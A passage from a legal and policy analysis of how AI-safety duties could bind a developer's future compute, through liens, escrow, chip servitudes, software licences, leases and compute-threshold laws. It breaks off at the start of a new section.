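| Cloud rental | 30,000 | Only if the provider grants a lien | The provider's existing lenders |

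The lien attaches to 200,000 of the 250,000 chips (80%), and the institute can expect to rank first on 160,000 (64%). Both shares would be far smaller for a developer that rents much of its compute, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

A cloud customer has a contractual right to use the provider's chips. It can grant a lien over some of its rights under that contract, but the lien doesn't give the secured party a claim on the chips. With a true equipment lease, the lien likewise covers only the developer's remaining right to use the chips. But if the developer cannot cancel the lease and can keep the chips for a nominal sum at the end, American law usually treats the deal as a sale on credit, whatever the contract calls it. The developer then has an owner's rights, and its after-acquired clause can cover the chips.

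A subsidiary is a separate debtor, so it has to grant its own lien. The parent can promise to make each new subsidiary sign, but that takes a further step and more time. The parent can also pledge its shares in the subsidiary. After a default, the secured party could take control of those shares and, through them, the company that owns the chips and holds the cloud contracts. That control extends to whatever the subsidiary acquires later, but the subsidiary's own creditors still have first claim on its property.

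The lien works better in mergers. If another company merges into the developer, its chips become the developer's and the lien attaches to them, subject to any liens they already carry. If the developer merges into a buyer, the buyer can become a "new debtor" under section 9-203, as published by the New York State Senate. This happens when the buyer takes on the developer's obligations generally, including the secured one, and acquires substantially all its assets. The old agreement then covers any existing or later property of the buyer that fits the agreement's collateral description, with no new agreement needed.

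If a company with 400,000 chips absorbed the example developer, which has 200,000, a lien over "all AI chips" could extend to all 600,000. The buyer's lenders would usually rank ahead of the institute on the buyer's chips, so the institute might recover little money from those chips. The buyer could also keep its chips outside the lien by buying the developer's shares and keeping it as a subsidiary.

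### What happens in bankruptcy

An after-acquired clause generally stops covering new property when the debtor files for bankruptcy. Under section 552 of the US Bankruptcy Code, property that the debtor or its bankruptcy estate acquires after the filing is free of liens from earlier security agreements. The institute would keep its lien on chips the developer already owned, but the lien would not cover chips bought after the filing.

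Proceeds are an exception. If the company sells chips that the lien covers and uses the money to buy new ones, the lien can usually extend to the new chips, unless the court finds this unfair. The court may also grant a replacement lien on new property to protect a creditor whose collateral is losing value. A lender would normally ask for one at the start of the case, and the institute should too.

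Liens on chips that arrived shortly before the bankruptcy filing may be at risk as well. The bankruptcy estate can sometimes cancel a transfer made in the 90 days before the filing if it improved one creditor's position on an existing debt. A lien on a new chip is treated as transferred when the developer gains rights in the chip, even if the developer signed the security agreement years earlier. If a developer has 250,000 chips and its fleet has grown steadily at 2.5 times a year, about 20% of them, or around 50,000, will have arrived in those 90 days.

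Even where the lien survives, a bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most attempts to enforce it, and the institute would need the court's permission to seize anything. Bankruptcy would be an expensive way for a healthy developer to escape a reporting duty. The greater danger is an insolvent developer, whose chips may be sold quickly to the highest bidder.

### CoreWeave's 2026 loans

Lenders already commit money against chips that are not yet installed. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents compute to customers including OpenAI and Anthropic, closed three delayed-draw loans in 2026. In a delayed-draw loan, the lenders commit the full amount at the start and the borrower draws it in stages as it buys equipment.

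The largest of these loans, $8.5 billion to CoreWeave, closed in March. Latham & Watkins (2026), which represented the banks that structured it, said the loan was secured by computing infrastructure and an associated customer contract. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reported that contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion backed the debt. In May, CoreWeave (2026) announced a $3.1 billion loan to buy and deploy infrastructure for two large customers, with funding timed to match deployment.

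The third loan, for $2.6 billion, followed in August. It lasts about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to CoreWeave (2026). CoreWeave can renew those contracts or rent the capacity to other customers, within limits set by the credit agreement. So the lenders were willing to rely on the chips without knowing who would use them in the last two years of the loan.

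The May loan is the most informative because CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) is public. The agreement calls for a first-priority security interest in nearly all the property of the borrower and its subsidiaries, whether "now owned or at any time hereafter acquired". The companies grant that interest in separate collateral agreements, which are not among the exhibits to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Under section 9-108, the American collateral agreement would have to describe the property more precisely than "all assets".

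The borrower could draw money until the end of September 2026. Each draw could cover up to 71.42% of the cost of the infrastructure, plus fees. Ordinarily, the borrower or one of its subsidiaries had to own the equipment by the time of the draw. The equipment also had to be at or near the data centre, and the rooms where CoreWeave would install it needed a working power supply. The lenders therefore agreed to the loan before the chips arrived, but paid most of the money only once there was equipment to serve as collateral.

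Within 60 days of each draw, the borrower had to give the lenders the serial numbers of the racks it had bought. If it received a document listing each GPU, it had to make reasonable efforts to pass that on too. The lien attaches through the general description, so it doesn't depend on this list. A safety agreement could do the same, using serial numbers to help inspectors find the chips while keeping every chip covered even if the list is late.

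New subsidiaries have to sign a supplement within 60 days. For American subsidiaries, the borrower can get another 30 days by asking, and the lenders' agent may add 45 more. The delay can total 135 days, which is tolerable for a lender with a five-year loan but long enough for a new subsidiary to complete a large training run. Canadian subsidiaries sign under a separate agreement, since Article 9 is American law.

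#### What the borrower may not do

The agreement also contains negative covenants, which are promises not to do certain things. With limited exceptions, the borrower and its subsidiaries may not:

- take on other debt, or grant other liens on their property;
- merge with another company, or form a joint venture;
- sell GPU servers, even under the exception for worn-out or surplus property;
- agree to supply cloud services outside the customer contracts behind the loan.

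The last of these is close to a governance rule, since it limits whom the borrower can serve. The lenders want it for financial reasons, but it shows that a company will accept restrictions on the use of its chips, including chips it doesn't have yet, in return for money to buy them.

These covenants would also restrict a later safety lien. One exception allows liens that don't secure borrowed money, up to a total of $25 million, about 0.8% of the loan. Another allows liens that secure "public or statutory obligations" incurred in the ordinary course of business. A lien backing a statutory reporting duty might qualify, although the lenders could object that a claim over the whole fleet falls outside the ordinary course of business. If neither exception applied, the borrower would be in default immediately, because the agreement gives no time to cure a forbidden lien.

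Getting a lien from CoreWeave, Inc. first would not help much if only the parent company signed, because each of the three loans has its own borrowing company. CoreWeave (2026) identified the March borrower as CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, and the other two are CoreWeave Financing DDTL V and CoreWeave Financing DDTL V-V. The parent's after-acquired clause would not reach chips that these companies bought directly. The institute would need the parent to promise that every future financing company would also sign before it bought or borrowed anything.

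Putting the safety duty into the loan itself may be easier. The May agreement already contains duties that have little to do with repayment, such as complying with data protection laws and not using the money in ways that violate sanctions. It could also require the borrower to report training runs, and a serious breach would let the lenders demand repayment and enforce their first-ranking lien. But the lenders could waive that right, and probably would if the borrower was paying on time and enforcement would put their money at risk. The institute would want its own right to object to a waiver.

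### What could a beneficiary do after a breach?

If CoreWeave's borrower defaults, the lenders can cancel any undrawn money, declare the loan due in full and use a secured party's remedies under the UCC. A safety institute would have no loan to call in, but it could try to seize, sell or disable the chips, or claim an agreed sum. Some of these remedies suit a safety duty much better than others.

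Article 9 lets a secured party take possession after a default, either through a court or by itself if it can do so without a breach of the peace. A public institute could not realistically remove 100,000 chips from a guarded, working data centre by itself, so in practice it would need a court order, as well as access to the building. CoreWeave's borrower had to use its best efforts to get access agreements from its data centre landlords within 120 days of closing, so even professional lenders may release money before they have a clear right to enter. If the institute ranked behind a lender, it might also have to hand the chips over to that lender.

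Selling the chips could make things worse. The secured party must sell in a commercially reasonable way, which means seeking a good price, and the best bidder for a large batch of AI chips may well be another AI developer. A sale by a first-ranking secured party generally ends its lien and any lower-ranking ones. The new developer could then train models on the chips with no obligations to the institute, unless the sale terms required it to take on the duties.

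Disabling the chips comes closer to what the institute wants. A secured party may make equipment unusable without removing it, and later sell it where it stands. A temporary shutdown would stop the training run and preserve the chips' value. Permanent destruction would be much riskier, because a secured party is expected under Article 9 to recover value for everyone with an interest, and an institute that destroyed the chips could owe damages to the developer and its lenders. Even a short shutdown might cut off customers who had nothing to do with the breach. The agreement should specify which clusters the institute can stop and for how long.

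The developer can normally recover the chips before a sale by performing the secured obligation and paying the institute's costs. This works very well for a reporting duty, which the developer can perform by filing the report, but badly for a limit on training, because nobody can undo a finished run. A drafter should decide in advance what would count as a cure, such as handing the model over for testing or leaving the cluster idle for a fixed period.

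A claim for an agreed sum fits Article 9 best, but it leaves the developer with most of its compute. If the sum is $500 million and used chips sell for $20,000 each, the institute needs to sell 25,000 of the 200,000 chips its lien covers, and the developer can keep training on the other 175,000. A rich developer would probably just pay the sum, and the lien would matter mainly if the developer couldn't or wouldn't pay.

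The best remedy is probably a right to pause specified clusters until the developer complies, with an agreed sum as a backup. The lien gives the institute a claim that other creditors must take into account, but it does much less to stop the training quickly, because the developer still has the chips.

### Holding compute in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, an independent third party holds property until the parties meet the agreed conditions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers putting compute in escrow. The paper is about commitments between states, specifically how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It classes escrow among its more speculative options.

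In their version, the United States would place a significant number of AI chips in a jurisdiction it had little control over. It could still use the chips remotely for training or inference, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. This reverses the usual arrangement under a lien, where the debtor keeps the property and the creditor has to seize it.

Patell and Guest see three difficulties, one of which is deciding when to return the property. If an escrow ends on a fixed date, a state can behave well until then, collect its assets and break its promise. Compute is attractive as escrowed property because the depositor can keep using it, so the escrow can last indefinitely. Patell and Guest also suggest returning the assets only after a long period has passed since the United States reached some threshold in AI development, which would give other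 states time to negotiate or catch up.

The size of the deposit is also hard to set. A very large deposit may be politically impossible, while a small one won't deter a state that expects to gain a great deal by breaking its word. Powerful AI makes this harder because it might create so much wealth that a deposit that seems enormous today would become trivial.

The last difficulty is that a state with powerful AI might take the chips back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed a breach, which would force the aggressor to attack the escrow site and its main target at the same time. This assumes the host notices quickly and is willing to act.

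A company could make a similar arrangement with a safety institute, using an independent data centre operator as the host. The third difficulty would be much smaller, since a company that broke into the data centre would face the police. Developers also already train remotely on chips that cloud providers control. The host could cut off access in minutes, whereas an institute with only a lien might wait weeks for a court order.

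The problem of how much to deposit would remain, and growth would make it worse. If the example developer put 50,000 of its first 100,000 chips in escrow, the deposit would fall from half its fleet to 20% a year later, when it had 250,000 chips. To keep the deposit at half, the developer would have to send the host 75,000 of its 150,000 new chips, or arrange for the host to hold as many. It could promise to do this, but each transfer would be a separate step that it could delay. Lenders that finance particular data centres, as CoreWeave's do, would also have to agree, because they care a good deal about where the chips are and who can switch them off.

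## Can an obligation stay with a chip when it is sold or leased?

A contract or a lien requires the developer to make a promise or grant a claim. A restriction could instead start with the chipmaker. If every chip were sold with a duty to report large training runs, a developer's later purchases would already be restricted, without the developer having to agree to anything further. But the chipmaker has a contract only with its own customer, and a chip may pass through a server builder, a cloud company and a dealer before a developer uses it.

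Courts have enforced servitudes (restrictions that bind later owners) on land for nearly two centuries, but they have mostly refused to enforce them on chattels (movable property, such as chips). A restriction printed on a chip or its invoice would therefore probably not bind anyone after the first buyer. Leases and software licences work better, because the owner or maker keeps some legal right after handing over the chip.

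### Why land is different

In *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848), an English court stopped the owner of the garden in Leicester Square from building on it. An earlier buyer had promised to keep the garden open, and the new owner knew about the promise when he bought. *Contract-Wrapped Property* (D'Onfro, 2024), a law review article that opposes attaching such obligations to goods, says the decision greatly expanded the range of promises that could bind later landowners. American land buyers can usually find these promises in public land records, but no comparable record exists for goods in general.

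Suppose a maker sells chips to a dealer, who promises to resell them only to companies that report their large training runs. The dealer then sells them to a developer that doesn't report its runs. The maker can sue the dealer for breach of contract, but it has no contract with the developer. If the developer knew about the promise and deliberately got the dealer to break it, the maker might have a claim for interference with contract. D'Onfro discusses a similar example about roses and concludes that the likely remedy would be damages. With a servitude, the maker could ask a court to order the developer to comply, and perhaps also anyone who later bought the chips knowing about the restriction.

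### Ships, tobacco and heel pads

English judges at first seemed willing to treat goods like land. In *De Mattos v Gibson* (1858), a merchant had hired a ship to carry coal, and the shipowner had mortgaged the ship to a lender who knew about the hire. The court temporarily stopped the lender from interfering with the voyage. Lord Justice Knight Bruce reasoned that someone who acquires land or movable property knowing of an earlier contract about its use should not use it in a way that breaks that contract. However, the merchant failed to get a permanent order at the full hearing.

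Later judges would not extend the idea to ordinary trade. *The New Servitudes* (Van Houweling, 2008) describes two decisions from 1904. In one, the tobacco company Taddy had printed minimum retail prices on its boxes and invoices, with a statement that anyone accepting the goods agreed to them. A retailer who knew the terms bought the tobacco from a wholesaler and charged less. The court held that such conditions "do not run with goods". In the other, the Court of Appeal refused to enforce a minimum price printed inside the lids of boxes of shoe heel pads.

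A court once more held a ship's buyer to an earlier hire in *Lord Strathcona Steamship Co v Dominion Coal Co* (1926). A coal company had hired a ship for a series of summer seasons, and the ship changed hands during that time. The last buyer knew about the hire and had agreed with the seller to respect it, but then refused. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from Canada, ordered the buyer not to use the ship in any way inconsistent with the hire. It stressed the coal company's continuing interest in the ship.

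In *Port Line v Ben Line Steamers* (1958), Mr Justice Diplock thought *Strathcona* was wrong. In his view, even if it was right, it would not help the company that had hired the ship. The buyer had not known exactly what rights that company had, and had not broken them, because the government had requisitioned the ship. He also thought the only remedy under *Strathcona* was an order against use inconsistent with the hirer's rights, so the company could not claim money.

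These cases would give a beneficiary little to rely on against a chip's second owner. A printed notice would probably fail for the same reason Taddy's did. The beneficiary would have a better argument if the buyer actually knew the terms and the beneficiary had its own interest in using the chips. A customer that had already reserved the chips would have such an interest, but a safety institute does not.

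It also matters whether the duty requires an owner to do something or only forbids something. *De Mattos* and *Strathcona* concerned orders not to do something, and D'Onfro notes that even for land, only a few countries, notably the United States and Israel, allow wide-ranging servitudes that make an owner perform specific acts. A drafter could turn a reporting duty into a prohibition, such as "nobody may use this chip in a large training run that they have not reported." An inspection duty is harder to reword this way because the owner has to let the inspector into a building.

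### Restrictions on goods in American courts

American courts took much the same position. In *John D. Park & Sons v Hartman* (1907), a medicine manufacturer tried to enforce its minimum prices against a discount seller that knew about them but had never agreed to them. A federal appeals court said that "a contract restricting the use or controlling subsales cannot be annexed to a chattel".

California is a partial exception. In 1959, one of its appeal courts held a later buyer of damaged containers of Kraft fruit salad to an agreement to repackage them. D'Onfro explains that the court wanted to protect Kraft's brand, and that it required the restriction to benefit the seller's own business directly. In a 2023 case about Oscar statuettes, the California Court of Appeal read this decision as allowing servitudes on chattels in some situations. This exception could be useful because Nvidia,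 OpenAI and Anthropic all have their headquarters in California. Nvidia might argue that a dangerous training run on its chips would damage its reputation, but a court could easily find that harm less direct than the harm to Kraft from bad fruit salad sold in its containers.

#### Patents run out at the first sale

A patent lets its holder stop others from making, using or selling an invention, even those who have no contract with the holder. But under the doctrine of patent exhaustion, the holder loses this control over a particular item after an authorised sale, so a chip maker can't use its patents to bind later buyers of a chip it has sold either.

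The Supreme Court has wavered on whether a patent holder can restrict how a product is used after selling it. Van Houweling recounts that in 1873 the Court refused to enforce a territorial limit against an undertaker who had bought patented coffin lids. In 1912 it let the manufacturer of a mimeograph, an early copying machine, require users to buy its own ink and paper, but it overruled that decision five years later. In 1992 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, allowed such restrictions again, in a case about a medical device.

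In *Quanta v LG* (2008), LG had licensed Intel to make and sell microprocessors and chipsets that used LG's patents. LG refused to license Intel's customers to combine those parts with other companies' components, and it had Intel tell them so. The computer maker Quanta combined them anyway. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that LG could not sue Quanta for patent infringement, because LG had authorised Intel's sales and those sales had exhausted its patent rights in those parts. The Court left open whether LG had any rights under a contract.

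Nine years later, *Impression Products v Lexmark* removed most of the remaining doubt. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. Other companies bought the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them. The Supreme Court rejected the 1992 rule and held that Lexmark's sales, including those abroad, had exhausted its patent rights in the cartridges, whatever restrictions it had tried to impose. Lexmark could still enforce its contracts against its own customers.

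So a developer that buys a second-hand Nvidia chip does not infringe Nvidia's patents by ignoring a notice on it, even a clear one. Patents are still useful against a manufacturer that needs a licence to make the chips. The patent holder could license that manufacturer to sell only to companies that had signed a reporting agreement. A sale to anyone else would be unauthorised, and a buyer that knew this could be infringing too. Van Houweling gives an example from 1938, when a company licensed to make amplifiers for radios knowingly sold them for use in cinemas. But an authorised sale exhausts the patent, so an approved developer can resell its chips and the patent holder has no patent claim against the next owner.

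### Should the law allow servitudes on chips?

Scholars have argued about servitudes on chattels since 1928, when the law professor Zechariah Chafee wrote in favour of enforcing some of them. He was less enthusiastic when he returned to the subject in 1956. Robinson (2004), in *Personal Property Servitudes*, calls the courts' traditional hostility to them misguided and thinks good reasons for refusing such restrictions are rarer than people assume. He also points out that manufacturers can now build restrictions into digital products, which may make a legal ban ineffective.

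Klerman and Bechtold give the most developed defence in *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited* (2024). They think that later buyers can learn of a restriction from registries and electronic tags, and that registration and renewal fees would discourage people from creating restrictions of little value. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Donald Kochan adds that an owner who is free to keep something should be free to sell it on conditions. Buyers will pay less for restricted goods, so a sensible seller will add a restriction only if it is worth more than the lost revenue.

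Van Houweling is warier. She is concerned that restrictions can be hard to discover and understand, may become obsolete, and can harm outsiders. D'Onfro wants courts to reject servitudes on chattels altogether, and worries that courts are creating them by accident through contract law.

Her main example is roofing shingles. The manufacturer Tamko prints terms on its packaging that require arbitration of disputes, and in one case it moulded a notice referring to its terms into every shingle. Roofers open and discard the packaging, so homeowners may never see the terms. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, still held homeowners to the terms in 2018 because they had authorised their roofers to buy the shingles and thereby accept the terms. Oklahoma's Supreme Court decided the opposite in 2019. D'Onfro objects that the parties argued only about contract law, so the courts never considered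 whether a restriction should be able to follow a shingle from owner to owner.

A chip maker could argue, as Tamko did, that a company hired by a developer to buy and install its servers accepted the maker's terms on the developer's behalf. The argument is much weaker once the chips are resold. Tamko made it against a couple who had bought their house in a foreclosure sale, but the court never ruled on it because Tamko failed to produce an authenticated copy of the agreement. A company that bought chips from a lender after a default would be in a similar position to that couple.

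#### What changes when the goods are AI chips

The objection about information costs is strongest for cheap goods. In another review for Jotwell, David Fagundes summarises law professor Christina Mulligan's argument by comparing two purchases. It makes sense to spend $1,000 checking for restrictions on a $200,000 plot of land, but not on a $200 watch. The check adds 0.5% to the price of the land and 500% to that of the watch. If a batch of 30,000 chips costs $1 billion, or about $33,000 each, a check costing $100 per chip would add only 0.3%. AI chips also have serial numbers, and the companies that buy most of them already use lawyers to negotiate long contracts.

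Van Houweling's account of patent law supports treating these buyers differently. She suggests that courts enforce restrictions more readily against licensed manufacturers than against ordinary buyers, partly because a manufacturer has to study its licence anyway. A cloud company placing a billion-dollar order is more like that manufacturer than like someone buying a watch. A university buying 20 used chips from a dealer is less like the manufacturer.

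D'Onfro makes the good counterpoint that if courts enforce some servitudes on chattels, buyers of all chattels will have to check for them. A legislature could avoid most of that checking by allowing servitudes only on a defined class of AI chips. She too thinks that any new form of property should come from legislatures rather than courts.

Competition is a more serious worry for chips than for most goods because a few companies make nearly all of them, so a buyer who dislikes one maker's terms has few alternatives. Several of the restrictions that courts refused to enforce, such as those on tobacco, medicine and coffin lids, were meant to keep prices up or divide a market by territory. A duty to report training runs does neither, but a powerful maker could add commercial restrictions and describe them as safety measures. Van Houweling points out that a servitude makes harm to competition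 worse because it binds more people for longer than a contract between two companies. The right to enforce or change a safety restriction should therefore belong to a public body rather than the maker.

Kochan's point about prices also implies that chip makers would probably impose fewer safety restrictions voluntarily than society needs. A maker would lose revenue by adding one, while most of the benefit would go to the public.

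How much waste a restriction would cause depends on its wording. D'Onfro fears that restrictions will turn usable goods into rubbish, especially when nobody can find the company that imposed them. Chips can last long enough for this to matter, since Nvidia's A100s are still in commercial use after six years. A rule against reselling chips without the maker's consent could leave many of them idle if the maker closed or didn't answer. But a duty that applies only to large training runs would rarely affect a hospital or university using old chips for other work. An expiry date would limit the problem further, as would the renewal fees that Klerman and Bechtold propose.

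D'Onfro also outlines rules for courts that insist on enforcing some servitudes. If the goods have no durable label, a court could enforce a restriction on use against a buyer who knew about it, unless the restriction was irrational, unconscionable or unreasonably harmful to competition. To encourage reuse, she would let certain businesses, which she calls clearinghouses, sell goods free of all restrictions. This exception is sensible for shingles and old clothes, but it would let an AI developer avoid its duties by buying chips through a clearinghouse, so a legislature should exclude large batches of AI chips from it.

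### Licensing the software a chip needs

An AI chip is of little use without its firmware, the basic software that runs on the device, and its drivers, which let a computer's operating system control it. The maker usually owns the copyright in both, so it can sell the chip outright while only licensing the software. Later owners need the software too, so the copyright gives the maker a legal claim against them that doesn't depend on a chain of contracts.

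The claim rests largely on *MAI Systems v Peak Computer* (1993). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that running a program makes a copy of it in the computer's memory, so running it without permission can infringe copyright. The court also held that customers who had only licensed the software did not get the protection the law gives owners of a copy. D'Onfro reports that scholars have uniformly criticised the decision, but it remains the main reason a software licence can work like a servitude on the machine.

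Nvidia has used a software licence to restrict where people run its chips. Its GeForce graphics cards are made for gaming but can also run AI models. In late 2017, Nvidia changed the licence for the GeForce drivers to exclude use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. A company could still install a GeForce card in a data centre, but it had no licence to run Nvidia's driver there. Because the licence applies to whoever runs the driver, a maker can impose a rule this way on second-hand cards as well as new ones. The restriction also protected sales of Nvidia's more expensive data-centre chips, which is why competition authorities might take an interest in such rules.

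A driver license with a safety clause could exclude large training runs that the user hasn't reported to a named institute. The clause might also apply to some chips that the maker sold years earlier, because the new terms would come with any new driver version a developer installs to get better performance or run newer software. A developer that didn't want the new version could keep using its old driver under the old terms.

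It is less certain that a court would enforce this through copyright. In *MDY Industries v Blizzard* (2010), which concerned a program that played the game World of Warcraft automatically, the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a promise in a licence is not in itself copyright infringement. A user infringes only by exceeding the licence's limits in a way that involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. "The user shall file a report" looks like a promise, which the maker can enforce only as a contract. The maker would have a better chance of enforcing "This licence does not cover unreported training runs" through copyright, although a court might still think that reporting has too little to do with copying. Some courts also refuse to enforce a copyright when its owner is misusing it, particularly to restrain competition.

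The licence belongs to the maker, so a safety institute would need a separate agreement to stop the maker from waiving or rewriting the terms. A developer with enough engineers could also write its own driver, if the chip's design allowed it. And a licence by itself is only a legal restriction, which a developer can ignore if it thinks nobody will notice. (A chip that refuses to run without a valid digital key is a technical restriction.)

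### Leasing chips instead of selling them

A leasing company avoids the problem of binding later owners by remaining the owner. It can make reporting and inspection conditions of the lease, and if the developer violates those conditions, it can end the lease and demand the chips back. If the developer sold a leased chip, the leasing company could usually recover it even from a buyer who knew nothing about the lease, because the developer did not own it. This applies only if the deal is a true lease, since a leasing company has only a lien on the chips if the deal is really a sale on credit.

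Leasing may soon cover a large number of chips. In 2026, Nvidia announced a $500 billion arrangement with financial firms including Apollo, KKR, Brookfield, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs. Pinsent Masons' *AI chip financing*, a law firm's analysis of the deal, explains the steps:

1. One or more of the financial firms set up a finance vehicle, which borrows money and buys chips from Nvidia.
2. The vehicle leases the chips to a technology company.
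3. The company pays rent, which the vehicle uses to repay its investors.
4. Nvidia guarantees that the chips will keep at least 25% of their original value throughout the lease, and covers the loss if they fall below that.

If the vehicles spent all $500 billion on chips at $33,000 each, they could buy about 15 million, so a standard safety clause in every lease would cover a great deal of new compute. Each new batch would need its own lease or an addition to an existing one, and a developer that delayed signing would also delay getting the chips. The terms that Pinsent Masons advises customers to check include rent, early termination, hardware upgrades and export compliance, but no condition about AI safety.

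Nvidia could not use its patents to impose such a condition, because it sells the chips to the vehicle and the sale exhausts its patent rights in them. But the investors need Nvidia's guarantee, so Nvidia could offer it only to vehicles that put the safety clause in their leases. A government could ask or require Nvidia to do this.

The investors would probably object to a clause that let somebody end a lease over a missing report, because they would much rather keep collecting rent. Suppose a vehicle buys $1 billion of chips and still owes $600 million when the lease is ended over the developer's breach. If the chips are then worth only $200 million, Nvidia pays $50 million to bring their value up to the guaranteed $250 million, and the vehicle is $350 million short. A better clause would let an independent body suspend large training runs on the leased chips while the developer kept paying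 rent, so the developer would bear the cost of its breach.

The drafter also has to decide who reports. Pinsent Masons identify the same uncertainty in export controls, where it may be unclear whether the owner or the user is responsible for compliance, and what happens when the owner leases the chips out. The user should report training runs, since it knows what it ran, while the owner could report where the chips are and who has them. When a lease ends, the owner can include the same conditions in the next one. If it sells the chips instead, the conditions bind the new owner only if it agrees to them.

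### Applying this to the example developer

Suppose Nvidia made all 250,000 of the example developer's chips and began adding a reporting duty to its sales terms and software licences on the day the developer's own obligation took effect. The table shows whom each method would bind if courts enforce the software licence.

| Batch | Chips | Nvidia's sales terms | Nvidia's software licence | A lease |
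|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stock | 100,000 | Nobody, since the sale came first | The developer, once it installs a driver with the new terms | Nobody |
| Cash purchase | 60,000 | The developer, if it bought directly from Nvidia | The developer | The developer, if it leases instead of buying |
| Purchase loan | 30,000 | The developer, but probably not a buyer after a default | The developer, and a buyer after a default | The developer, if it leases instead of borrowing |
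| Subsidiary | 20,000 | The subsidiary, if it bought directly | The subsidiary | The subsidiary, if it leases |
| Cloud rental | 30,000 | The provider, if it bought directly | Whoever runs the licensed software | The provider, and the developer if the provider passes the terms on |
| Merger | 10,000 | The developer, if the merged company bought directly | The developer | The developer, if it takes over the merged company's lease |

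The software licence covers the most chips, including those that reach the developer through a dealer, but its legal basis is the least certain. A lease covers fewer chips but gives the beneficiary firmer rights over them. Sales terms add little if the developer doesn't buy directly from Nvidia.

All three methods miss chips from other makers. Suppose the subsidiary bought its 20,000 chips from AMD, and the provider's 30,000 are Google TPUs. Nvidia's restrictions could then cover at most 100,000 of the 150,000 new chips. The other 50,000 would be enough for three simultaneous training runs on the scale of Llama 3 405B. The developer could also choose AMD or Google for its next order to avoid the duty, which gives Nvidia a good reason not to impose it alone.

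Google is a particularly difficult case because it designs TPUs and also trains its own models on them. It could restrict the TPUs it sells or rents to others, but no outside seller can restrict the ones it keeps. If the chip makers agreed among themselves to impose the same terms, they would face the antitrust risks of any agreement between competitors. A legislature could require those terms from every maker that sells in its market. It would still need a separate rule for chips that makers keep for their own use, so it might find it simpler to impose the duty on developers directly.

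## Can laws and export licences cover future chips without listing them?

Laws can cover future chips without listing them, because a legislature can impose a duty that applies whenever a specified event happens. The duty covers new chips without anyone signing anything or the owner agreeing. The difficulty is choosing the event. A rule about large training runs covers both rented and owned chips, but the government may not learn about a cluster until someone trains on it. A rule about exports can apply before anyone switches the chips on, but it misses chips that never leave the country.

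### Duties that begin with a large training run

The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold in arithmetic operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it takes more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

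California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and adds a test of company size. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large ones must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

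New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. Later amendments brought the definitions close to California's, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

None of these thresholds depends on who owns the chips. The number of operations in a run is roughly:

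operations = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations per second at its peak, and we assume it reaches 40% of that in training. One chip then performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. A developer would need about 32,000 H100s to reach the American threshold in that time, and about 3,200 to reach the European one. The example developer's 30,000 rented chips could reach 10^26 operations in about 96 days, and its subsidiary's 20,000 could do so in about 145. If the subsidiary did the training, it would itself be a frontier developer, and its parent's revenue would count towards the $500 million.

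A fixed list of chips covers a smaller share of a growing fleet each year, while a fixed threshold covers more training runs. A developer that can perform 4 × 10^25 operations in 90 days will be able to perform 10^26 a year later if its compute grows 2.5-fold. But developers also learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a dangerous model might eventually stay below the threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold and can designate models that fall below it. California requires a state department to review its definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature.

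The level of the threshold also affects which models are covered. Meta estimated that training its Llama 3 405B model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the European threshold but less than half the American one.

These laws cover future chips easily partly because they require little information about chips. None of the three makes a developer count its chips or admit inspectors to a data centre. The European act requires developers to document how much computation they used for training, but cloud providers have no general duty to confirm the figure. A developer could stop a training run just short of the threshold, or describe two stages of training as two different models. California's definition addresses the second tactic by adding later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total.

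### Reporting a cluster on acquiring it

In Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry.

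Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if it met three conditions:

1. The machines were together in one data centre.
2. Networking of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them.
3. They could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

The third condition is equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision, or 100,000 at 16-bit. The section also required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

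In September 2024, Commerce proposed making these reports quarterly. They would have covered the large training runs and clusters that companies had or planned to have within six months. The proposal kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never finalized the proposal.

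Under the proposal, the government would have learned about new chips earlier than it can under a training threshold, sometimes before the chips arrived. The proposal would also have covered cloud providers, since they possess the clusters that their customers rent. However, to add up one developer's compute, the government would have had to work out which customers were using each provider's cluster.

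It would also have missed smaller clusters. In the running example, the developer would have to report its 60,000 cash-bought chips if it connected them all in one cluster and counted 8-bit operations. None of the other batches would be large enough. A developer with five separate sites of 45,000 chips each would have 225,000 chips and no reportable cluster. A better rule would count all the chips that a company and its affiliates own or rent, and require a report each time the total grew by a set amount, such as 10,000 H100-equivalents.

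### A limit that grows with the fleet

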